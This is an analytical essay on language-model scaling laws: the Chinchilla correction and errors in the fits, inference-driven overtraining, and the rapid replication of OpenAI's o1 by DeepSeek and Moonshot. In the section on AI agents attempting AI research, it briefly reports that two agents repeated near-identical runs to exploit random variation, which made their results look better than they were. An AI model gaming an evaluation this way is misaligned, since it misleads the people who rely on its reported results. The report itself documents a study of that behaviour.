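In hindsight, finding the mistake required little compute. Porian and colleagues used about 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations for one of their scaling experiments and the search for good settings combined, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. They had the advantage of knowing which answer they were trying to explain, but any company able to train a model the size of GPT-3 could have run the test.

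### Errors in DeepMind's own fit

DeepMind's paper had a numerical mistake of its own. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of its data points and refitted the formula. They estimated B at about 2,085, with a standard error of about 1,300, while DeepMind had published 410.7. The fitted exponents also changed, and the model-size exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.51.

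DeepMind had also reported an implausibly narrow interval for the exponent with this method, only 0.001 wide. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms from the original figure that the width should be about 0.045, and notes that DeepMind's team acknowledged the problem. A common shortcut, starting each repeat of the fit from the same finished solution, reproduces the narrow interval.

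These errors would have mattered to a rival that relied on the formula. For GPT-3's budget, DeepMind's unrounded constants give an optimum of about 31 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens, or 56 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants give about 53 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, almost exactly the result of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who used that rule therefore got better estimates than those who used the formula.

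Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ from those implied by the model dimensions listed beside them, by as much as 15.2 percent. The team fitted the formula with three different readings of the model sizes, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time. When they deliberately distorted the sizes, multiplying every size by the same factor left the ratio constant across compute budgets, but adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters made it rise or fall with compute. OpenAI made roughly this second type of error when it left out the embedding parameters.

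Researchers are still working on the formula, and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that combines features of OpenAI's and DeepMind's. But the practical advice to increase model size and data together has held up in every check so far.

### Who changed course

Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, came out just after the Chinchilla paper but did not follow its scaling laws. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, note that PaLM had only 1.44 training tokens per parameter, and think Google probably trained it before the new scaling laws existed. If they are right, the correction came too late for PaLM even though Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, Alphabet.

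Google changed course with PaLM 2. Its May 2023 technical report describes Google's own scaling experiments, which also found, as DeepMind had, that model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion. The largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than PaLM, although Google used more compute to train it.

Two companies outside the group of leading developers followed the paper more directly in 2023. The AI chip maker Cerebras trained its Cerebras-GPT models, the largest of which has 13 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. The financial data company Bloomberg used DeepMind's results to choose 50 billion parameters for BloombergGPT and trained it on about 570 billion tokens, or about 11 per parameter. That ratio is lower than Cerebras's but more than six times GPT-3's.

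Meta followed part of the advice. Of its first LLaMA models, released in February 2023, it trained the largest, with 65 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same combination as Chinchilla. It trained the smallest, with about 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or roughly 150 per parameter. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's team cited the lower cost of running small models as its inspiration.

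OpenAI's reaction is harder to trace because the company withheld GPT-4's size and training data. Ho and colleagues think that by the time OpenAI trained GPT-4, it probably understood scaling laws better than it had in its 2020 paper. This is an inference from the timing, and there are signs that OpenAI had found the error before DeepMind published it.

The Chinchilla paper's influence on other developers is better supported than that of OpenAI's 2020 paper. In 2021, developers used GPT-3's training total of 300 billion tokens regardless of model size. After March 2022, they chose very different totals and cited DeepMind's result as a reason. The knowledge could also spread through the paper's authors, some of whom later left DeepMind for competitors.

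Many developers adopted DeepMind's method as well as its conclusion. Porian and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and the developers of MiniCPM, a family of small Chinese models, each repeated part of DeepMind's analysis in 2024. The MiniCPM team found that its models needed more text per parameter than DeepMind recommended, and attributed this to better model designs. Porian and colleagues used most of the same improvements and still got a result close to DeepMind's. The published ratio gave these teams a good starting point, but they still took their own measurements.

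### Why developers trained past the ratio

The Chinchilla rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute. It ignores the cost of running the model afterward, which researchers call inference. A model performs about 6N operations for each token in training and about 2N for each token it reads or writes in use. A company that expects heavy use should therefore minimize

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens in use)

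while keeping the loss at the level it wants. Every parameter it removes makes all later use cheaper. To make up for the lost capacity, it has to train the smaller model on more text.

Sardana and colleagues consider a 13-billion-parameter model that will process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. Running it takes 5.2 × 10²² operations. Running a 7-billion-parameter model instead would take 2.8 × 10²², a saving of 2.4 × 10²². The smaller model needs about 0.7 × 10²² more operations in training to reach the same quality, so the net saving is 1.7 × 10²², or 17 percent of the total.

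The advantage of training a smaller model on more text grows with use. "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" recommends 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text to match a Chinchilla-style model with 30 billion parameters, if users will need 10 trillion tokens. This reduces total compute for training and use by 28 percent. If a company expects far fewer tokens in use than in training, the original Chinchilla ratio remains close to the best choice. The company must therefore estimate demand before it trains the model.

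To test whether small models keep improving over very long training runs, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling even at the highest ratio, which they tried only on their smallest model. It fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so a developer relying on one would overestimate the benefit of the extra training.

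Meta went much further in this direction with its later models, training Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. Meta paid for the extra training, but every company that ran the models shared in the savings because anyone could download them.

DeepMind's paper contributed to the trend toward smaller models even though Meta was no longer following its rule. It showed that a model with 70 billion parameters could beat one four times larger, which made small models a credible choice for developers that wanted strong results. The paper also noted that smaller models would take less compute to adapt and could run on less powerful hardware. DeepMind did not release Chinchilla, so rivals had to train their own models.

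### How much compute the correction saved

The value of the correction depends on the size of the compute budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) assume that DeepMind's formula is right and calculate the loss of a model trained exactly according to the 2020 rule. They then calculate how much compute a developer would need to reach the same loss with DeepMind's split of compute between model size and data. Comparing the two budgets gives the compute-equivalent gain.

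They put the gain at 3.7 for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. Their equation gives only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, but 11 at GPT-3's budget. The reason is that the 2020 rule reduces the number of tokens per parameter by a factor of 2.9 with every tenfold increase in compute, while the best ratio stays about the same. In Gundlach and colleagues' version of the 2020 rule, a developer uses:

- 23 tokens per parameter at 10¹⁹ operations
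- 8 tokens per parameter at 10²⁰ operations
- 0.2 tokens per parameter at GPT-3's budget

The two rules therefore agree at about the scale of OpenAI's small experiments and differ more as budgets grow. Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation and found a smaller gain, rising from a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to a factor of 4 for those on the scale of PaLM.

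Gundlach and colleagues caution that it's unclear which rule many developers used. The large models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on more text than the 2020 rule recommends, so their developers wasted less compute than the strict calculation implies. The table below applies the same method to four models as their developers actually trained them. One column uses DeepMind's rounded constants, as Gundlach and colleagues do, and the other uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted.

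| Model | Training compute | Gain with DeepMind's constants | Gain with refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | 1.5 × 10²³ | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 6.3 | 2.9 |

These figures are rough because each developer used different text and divided it into tokens differently. Using DeepMind's constants, matching GPT-3 under the corrected rule would take about a third of the compute used to train it, which is consistent with Cottier's estimate. Using the refitted constants, it would take about three-fifths. With either set, the gain from the corrected rule rises steadily with the compute budget.

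### Whether large or small developers gained more

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that "larger players gain more" from improvements of this kind. Suppose a leader has GPT-3's compute budget, a follower has a tenth as much, and both follow the 2020 rule exactly. The leader wastes a larger share of its compute, so matching its model would take only about four to five times as much compute as matching the follower's, if that compute were divided well between model size and training data. Once both adopt the correction, the leader's advantage returns to tenfold.

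A follower that trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, would have gained even less from DeepMind's paper. With a tenth of GPT-3's compute, it could train a model with 17.5 billion parameters on that much text, or about 17 tokens per parameter. That is close to the best ratio, which the follower would have reached by accident, so the paper would have saved it almost no training compute.

Small developers with limited compute could also learn from the Chinchilla paper that they did not need hundreds of billions of parameters to compete with GPT-3, and the smaller models they trained or downloaded cost less to run. These benefits depended on having enough training text, or on another developer releasing a well-trained model.

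The correction therefore helped compute-rich followers more than compute-poor ones. By publishing it, DeepMind gave up an advantage over its largest rivals. At Gopher's scale, keeping the result secret would have been equivalent to having about two to four times as much compute, as long as competitors kept copying GPT-3's proportions without noticing the mistake.

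## Would rivals have found the same laws without the papers?

Most of what OpenAI reported in its 2020 scaling laws paper was already in print, so rivals would probably have worked out the rest within a few months. The effect of the Chinchilla correction is harder to judge. OpenAI may have found its own mistake before DeepMind announced it, but most other developers of very large models were still copying GPT-3, and some might have continued for another year or more without the paper.

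The main evidence is repeated discovery. If several groups reach a result independently, withholding one group's paper should make little difference to everyone else. But AI developers hire one another's staff and read the same literature, so their discoveries may not be independent.

### What researchers knew before 2020

Theorists were predicting power laws for machine learning by the early 1990s, as Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, describe in a review of earlier work. In 1992 and 1993, Amari and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to calculate how a network's average error should fall as it sees more examples. With m examples, they expected the error to shrink in proportion to

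m^−β, where β is 0.5, 1 or 2

depending on assumptions about the problem. These were calculations about idealized problems, so they covered no measured range. They gave no exponents for real tasks and no guidance on compute.

In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu published measurements that had taken about 50 years of computing time on GPUs, the chips that train most AI models. They tested translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they divided the training data into random subsets, each about twice the size of the last, with the largest a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. They searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on each subset.

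The error followed a power law in all four tasks, but it fell more slowly than the theorists had expected. The exponent was about 0.3 for speech recognition and only 0.066 for models that predict the next word. Halving the error takes four times as much data at an exponent of 0.5, but about 36,000 times as much at 0.066. Changing the network's design raised or lowered the error overall but hardly changed the exponent.

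The largest speech model had 193 million parameters, and the word models trained on up to 40 percent of a billion-word collection. The team could not scale up much further because the largest models ran out of memory on their chips and the longest runs took six weeks.

Baidu's researchers also measured how the best model size grows with the amount of training data, D. For their word models, the best number of parameters rose as D^0.69. But they never turned this into a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data. They looked for the best model for a fixed amount of data, regardless of how much compute it took to train, whereas a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less data.

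A reader could have made a rough rule from their result by assuming that compute is proportional to parameters times data:

C ∝ D^0.69 × D = D^1.69

D ∝ C^0.59 and N ∝ C^0.41

With ten times the compute, Baidu's figures give a model 2.6 times as large and 3.9 times as much data. DeepMind's 2022 rule makes both 3.2 times as large, while OpenAI's 2020 rule gives a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data. Baidu's figures are closer to DeepMind's than OpenAI's are. This may be partly luck, since Hestness and colleagues at Baidu used an older type of network and were answering a different question. But they also reported that smaller training sets often need smaller batches, and they retuned their models when results strayed from the trend. OpenAI later used batches that were too large for its small models, which contributed to the error in its 2020 rule.

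Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined model size and data in one formula in September 2019, four months before OpenAI's paper. The team, based mainly at universities, trained networks of many sizes on subsets of nine datasets. Once a model does better than random guessing, their formula for its error is approximately

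a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that neither can remove. DeepMind used the same form for its Chinchilla analysis two and a half years later.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the formula to predict the results of larger runs on a language dataset and an image dataset. They based the predictions on models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the data, and their average errors were under 5 percent. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters and trained on 100 million words. The formula did not include compute, and a dataset's size alone does not determine how much compute training takes, because a model can read the same text several times.

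In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed how performance relates to compute, which earlier work had not done. They also extended the measurements to language models about 37 times larger, trained on more than 200 times as much text. Their most original practical contribution was a rule for dividing a compute budget, but it turned out to be wrong. A rival that never saw the paper would have missed useful evidence that the trend continued at larger scales, though it would also have avoided the faulty rule.

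### Why Baidu published first but did not lead

The work at Baidu and OpenAI was not fully independent. Dario Amodei, a co-author of OpenAI's 2020 paper who now runs Anthropic, worked at Baidu under its chief scientist, Andrew Ng, in late 2014. Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China’s Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* recounts an online debate after Amodei recalled that time in a podcast interview. The first project at Baidu was speech recognition, and Amodei noticed that the models improved with more data, more parameters and longer training.

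Baidu's paper on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, also provides some evidence from the time. Hestness and colleagues say its results show errors falling as a power law when a model of fixed size gets more training data. Amodei was the paper's first author, and Greg Diamos co-wrote both it and the 2017 study.

Amodei's recollection makes it likely that some of Baidu's experience reached OpenAI through a person as well as through publications, so the two companies' discoveries were not fully independent. But Amodei did not need the 2017 paper to learn that larger speech models did better, so withholding it might not have slowed OpenAI much. Still, noticing that pattern falls far short of fitting a formula that can predict the result of an expensive run.

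The claim that Baidu discovered scaling laws first is right about data and partly right about model size. Baidu's researchers published the power law for data and showed that the best model size grew predictably with the amount of data. OpenAI was the first to publish a law relating a language model's loss to the compute used to train it.

Other researchers knew about Baidu's result. Ethan Caballero, then a master's student at the Montreal AI institute Mila, recalled in a 2022 podcast interview (The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*) that the well-known researcher Ian Goodfellow was enthusiastic about it in 2017. Caballero also knew of the paper, but set it aside until about the middle of 2019, when another researcher argued that scaling would take over the field.

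We can only infer why Baidu did not build a very large language model from this result. One possible reason is that its own results made language look unpromising. Ten times the data roughly halved the error rate in speech recognition but lowered the loss of a word-level language model by only 14 percent. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but a company choosing where to improve its products could reasonably have concluded that extra data would help more in speech. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve much.

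OpenAI's exponents for language were also small. Unlike Baidu, OpenAI bet that a modest, steady fall in loss would bring useful new abilities, and it committed money to a single large run before anyone had shown that it would at GPT-3's scale. Baidu's team would also have needed new software to spread larger models across many chips.

According to Caballero, Jared Kaplan, lead author on OpenAI's 2020 paper, gave a similar explanation for why Google and Amazon did not train the largest models. In this account, the two companies had at least ten times as much compute as OpenAI and Anthropic, but divided it among many teams and never put all of it into one run. The account is second-hand and doesn't concern Baidu, but it fits Cottier's judgment that Google and DeepMind had the means to build a model like GPT-3 in 2020 but lacked the conviction.

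The two years between Baidu's paper and OpenAI's can support opposite conclusions about the effect of publication. The law was already public, so OpenAI's paper revealed less to rivals than its fame suggests. But developers with plenty of compute read about the law and did little with it, so publishing a result doesn't mean rivals would have used it soon.

### Who knew about the Chinchilla correction?

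In September 2021, six months before DeepMind published the correction, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly described a plan that fits it. He was answering questions at an online meeting of about 250 people, mostly from the forum LessWrong. According to *OpenAI*, The Decoder's news report on the event, Altman said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use significantly more compute, and that many people would be surprised by how much more capable AI could become without additional parameters.

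Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model of the same size with more compute normally means using more tokens. With ten times GPT-3's compute, a 175-billion-parameter model would train on 3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter, which is close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20. Under OpenAI's 2020 rule, the same compute would have gone to a model with about 940 billion parameters, trained on about 560 billion tokens.

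If Altman's remarks were accurately reported, OpenAI had stopped following its own rule by September 2021. But the remarks don't show that it had measured a better one. Altman said progress would come mainly from better data, algorithms and fine-tuning, and that GPT-4 would process longer passages of text, which also takes more compute. OpenAI could have wanted to avoid a larger model because it would cost more to run.

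The account is also second-hand. Nobody recorded the meeting, and The Decoder relied on a summary by a participant, who later removed it at Altman's request. Other second-hand reports of OpenAI's plans were badly wrong. A month earlier, Andrew Feldman, head of the chip maker Cerebras, had told *WIRED*, citing a conversation with OpenAI, that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. Altman denied this at the meeting. OpenAI later withheld GPT-4's size, so outsiders cannot easily check either forecast.

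Caballero's interview is weaker evidence, although people often cite it to show that scaling research was far ahead in private. Caballero says people at Google had mentioned language models "way bigger than GPT-3" that the company did not describe in papers, but declines to name a source. Such models would show that Google was scaling up in secret, but not that it knew how to do so efficiently. If anything, very large models suggest that Google was still following the old approach, as it did with its published model PaLM in 2022.

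Caballero also says that DeepMind had finished training Gopher and Chinchilla a year before their papers came out. If that is true of Chinchilla, DeepMind knew by about the spring of 2021 that its smaller model worked, and its rivals got the correction a year later than they could have. That is evidence of delayed publication, not of a second discovery. Caballero also repeats a comment from EleutherAI's online chat that OpenAI's Altman had made the same point six months before DeepMind. That comment refers to the September meeting, so it isn't independent evidence.

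Google's own experiments for PaLM 2 are better documented. They reproduced DeepMind's rule, which shows that Google had the staff and compute to derive it. But Google published its report 14 months after DeepMind, which has the same owner, and Google's researchers already knew what question to ask and what answer DeepMind had found. So did DeepSeek and the developers of MiniCPM when they ran their later checks.

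Work done after publication can confirm that a result is correct, but it cannot show when another developer would have found it. Few companies had a reason to look for DeepMind's result from scratch once it was published, so the absence of later independent discoveries does not show that rivals were incapable of making them.

### How hard is it to reinvent a method?

Experiments with AI agents offer some evidence on this question, because a tester can withhold a paper from a model and see whether it finds the result anyway. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI, which asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve how models learn after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which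 a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain by a generous measure, but only 15 percent after accounting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have adapted earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, according to Owen and Bye. Both models repeated nearly identical runs to take advantage of random variation, which made their results look better than they were.

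Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The idea was hard to find, which suggests that a published technique can be valuable, but these attempts suggest that a rival still needs skill to use it.

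Fable 5 did much better in a different test. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models to train a small language model to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible, again without internet access. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. After almost nine days, Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 percent of the gap, while GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 percent.

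Prime Intellect found that the agents all arrived at similar ideas and differed mainly in how well they ran and interpreted experiments. None invented a fundamentally new method. Their winning changes resembled published ones, so they may have been drawing on papers in their training data. Separate AI companies can also arrive at similar ideas because they have read the same papers. The agents also had the advantage of knowing that a better method existed, as did the rivals that matched OpenAI's o1 within months.

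Finding a scaling law is more like Prime Intellect's task than Epoch AI's. A team trains models of different sizes, compares their losses and fits a curve. This requires no new kind of algorithm, and the methods were public by 2019. Epoch AI's result is better evidence about new training techniques than about scaling laws, and it covers only one technique. AI agents are also an imperfect substitute for a company's researchers, who can work for years, talk to other laboratories and choose a different problem.

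In the Chinchilla case, the difficulty was deciding to check OpenAI's published scaling rule. Repeating the key experiments would have taken around a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, but DeepMind's correction came 26 months after OpenAI's paper. Developers that trusted the rule had little reason to use even that much compute to test it.

### How many months did each paper save?

These are rough estimates of how much sooner publication let developers use each result. They assume that the company behind each paper would otherwise have done the same research but kept it private, and that other publications, including the GPT-3 paper, would still have appeared.

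| Publication | Developers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scaling laws, 2020 | Google and DeepMind | 0–6 months |
| OpenAI's scaling laws, 2020 | Companies that copied GPT-3 | 0–3 months |
| DeepMind's correction, 2022 | OpenAI | 0–6 months |
| DeepMind's correction, 2022 | Google | 0–6 months |
| DeepMind's correction, 2022 | Most others | 6–18 months |

The papers by Baidu's team and by Rosenfeld and colleagues probably saved rivals very little time, since there is no clear case of a company training a much larger model because of either one. They may have made later research on scaling easier.

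Cottier judged that knowledge of GPT-3 sped up work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval from 1 to 18 months. If the 2020 scaling paper accounts for a third of that, the central estimate of its own effect is two months, and the upper end is six. One third is a guess, but GPT-3 seems to have had the larger influence. The estimate is lower for companies that copied GPT-3, because they could get the general trend from the GPT-3 paper and took little else from the scaling laws.

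If OpenAI already had the corrected rule in September 2021, DeepMind's paper saved it no time. If it didn't, it was at least planning a model that departed from the old rule, and would probably have measured the trade-off before a very expensive training run. Google could have learned the result from DeepMind without a publication, although PaLM suggests that such knowledge did not always reach it in time.

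The estimate of how long other developers would have taken to find the error depends on how often it was found. DeepMind made the only confirmed discovery in the 26 months after OpenAI's paper. If OpenAI also found the error, the rate was one discovery every 13 months. At those rates, the next discovery might have come 13 to 26 months later, and the company that made it might have kept it secret. But employees leaving DeepMind could have spread the finding sooner, and the cost of running large models was already pushing companies such as Naver toward smaller ones. A range of 6 to 18 months is therefore reasonable, though one or two discoveries are very little to base a rate on.

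Learning a rule a year earlier doesn't make a developer's models a year more advanced. At GPT-3's budget, knowing the correction was equivalent to having 1.6 to 3 times as much compute, depending on the version of DeepMind's formula. A developer whose effective compute grows tenfold every two years would make up that difference in about 5 to 11 months.

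## What did OpenAI's o1 chart give away when the method was withheld?

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI showed that a language model became much better at mathematics with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but did not explain how it trained the model. Just over four months later, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had models with similar scores and had published their methods. OpenAI's announcement probably led rivals to put more effort into this kind of training. But DeepSeek already had much of the technique, and experiments were still cheap enough for a company to try several approaches.

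### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes out a chain of thought, or a series of reasoning steps, before it answers. The post's chart has two panels, both showing o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, when the model gives one answer to each problem. Accuracy rises with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning in one panel, and with the compute o1 used to think about the problems in the other. The compute axes are logarithmic and have no units, so a rival could see that multiplying the compute kept raising accuracy, but not how much compute any point represented.

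In the text accompanying the chart, OpenAI wrote that its training was "highly data-efficient" and that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try a different approach when one failed. A rival could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had changed how it trained the model rather than invented a new type of network.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, the problems it was trained on, the algorithm or how its attempts were scored. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. But it released an early version, o1-preview, the same day it published the chart, so rivals could check that the improvement was real.

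### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning of this kind uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a coding task with tests. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives the attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
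3. The training software adjusts the parameters so that the model becomes more likely to write the successful attempts and less likely to write the failed ones.
4. The updated model moves on to new problems.

The method doesn't require people to write out reasoning for the model to copy. But it has to start from a pretrained model good enough to solve some of the problems occasionally, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce. It is also harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where no program can reliably judge the result.

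### How quickly others matched o1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, according to Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*. That was 130 days after OpenAI's post. Moonshot AI published its paper on Kimi k1.5 two days later.

| Model | Results published | AIME 2024, one answer per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI's earlier model) | September 2024 | 9.3% |
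| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% |
| Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | 77.5% |

The 2024 exams had only 30 problems in total, so R1's lead over o1 amounts to fewer than two problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent and o1 scored 77.3 percent. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. R1 was therefore roughly level with o1 overall, though not in every subject.

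Both developers described fairly simple methods. Moonshot rewarded correct final answers. It did not use tree search, in which a program explores many branching lines of reasoning, or a separate model to score each step. It also used the long-reasoning model to improve a version that gives short answers, and that version scored 60.8 percent on the AIME.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues describe R1-Zero, an experimental model they trained before R1. They started from DeepSeek's pretrained V3 model and gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate. They rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. According to the paper's revised version, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its responses also grew much longer, although nobody had told it to think for longer.

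The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. It calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

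- Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7.
- Each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6.

Training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If six of the eight were correct, each correct attempt would have an advantage of only 0.6, so the model learns more from a rare success than from a routine one. If all eight were right or all were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the model and penalizes it for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

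The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second network to predict how much reward an attempt will earn. That network is often about as large as the model itself. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of attempts, which saves memory and computation.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step and ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. After 8,200 steps, the team doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

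R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek first trained V3 on thousands of readable examples, which gave an AIME score of only 59.0 percent. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next it trained the model on about 800,000 examples of selected answers and other material, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1's final AIME score was only about two points above R1-Zero's, so R1-Zero's simpler procedure was enough to produce nearly all of the mathematical ability.

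### Why the experiments were affordable

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, and offers a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute after pretraining. The tenfold difference therefore mostly reflects the underlying models and is weak evidence about whose reinforcement learning was more efficient.

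Pretraining also accounts for most of R1's training compute. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU hours, or 3.75 percent of V3's pretraining compute. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for V3.

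In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that this low cost explained the quick replication. Every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, so increasing the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million could bring huge gains. Several companies with strong pretrained models could therefore build good reasoning models, but Amodei expected that to end as spending rose to hundreds of millions of dollars. He had an interest in the argument because he ran a competitor and was calling for stricter controls on chip exports to China, but the costs DeepSeek reported support his explanation for the quick replication.

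Knowing that a result is possible is also more useful when trying to reproduce it costs little, because a company the size of DeepSeek can afford some failed attempts at a few hundred thousand dollars each.

### Did the existence proof do the work?

Epoch AI cites reasoning models as possible evidence of a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing that system within seven months despite limited public information. But a rival could also have matched o1 because it was already doing similar research, had trained on o1's outputs, or had found the method in earlier papers.

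DeepSeek was already doing similar research. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's chart. It raised the score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on grade-school problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on competition problems. DeepSeek previewed R1 in November 2024, ten weeks after o1 appeared. A team starting from nothing probably could not have got that far in that time.

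OpenAI researcher Mark Chen said after R1's release that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had little reason to flatter a competitor, so this is good evidence that DeepSeek did not simply copy the method. But it doesn't show that DeepSeek would have found those ideas as soon without o1, because a team can work out a method independently while looking for something it knows exists. DeepSeek's earlier gains of about five points also gave it little reason to expect an improvement of more than 60.

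In *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Sequoia Capital called combining language models with this kind of reinforcement learning "a holy grail for many leading AI labs." Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many other companies had seen large gains from it too. Neither Sequoia nor Amodei said when the other companies made their discoveries, so some may have come after o1.

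The evidence that DeepSeek relied on o1's outputs is weaker. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, or training on another model's outputs, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). Distillation from o1 was possible even though OpenAI hid its raw reasoning. In late 2024, an academic group prompted o1 to write long solutions and trained another model on them.

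DeepSeek told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues do acknowledge that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, which could have helped V3 indirectly. But V3 solved only 15.6 percent of the AIME problems before reinforcement learning, so those answers had not made it a strong reasoner. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI's examples, but he told Scientific American that other laboratories' replications suggest its recipe works well enough without them.

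Earlier papers already contained many of the ingredients of o1's method. On the day OpenAI published its post, van Doorn (2024) started a discussion of it, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, in an online group for people who use AI to prove theorems. One participant, Jason Rute, called o1's approach "very reminiscent" of methods that combined search with reinforcement learning and already worked for formal proofs.

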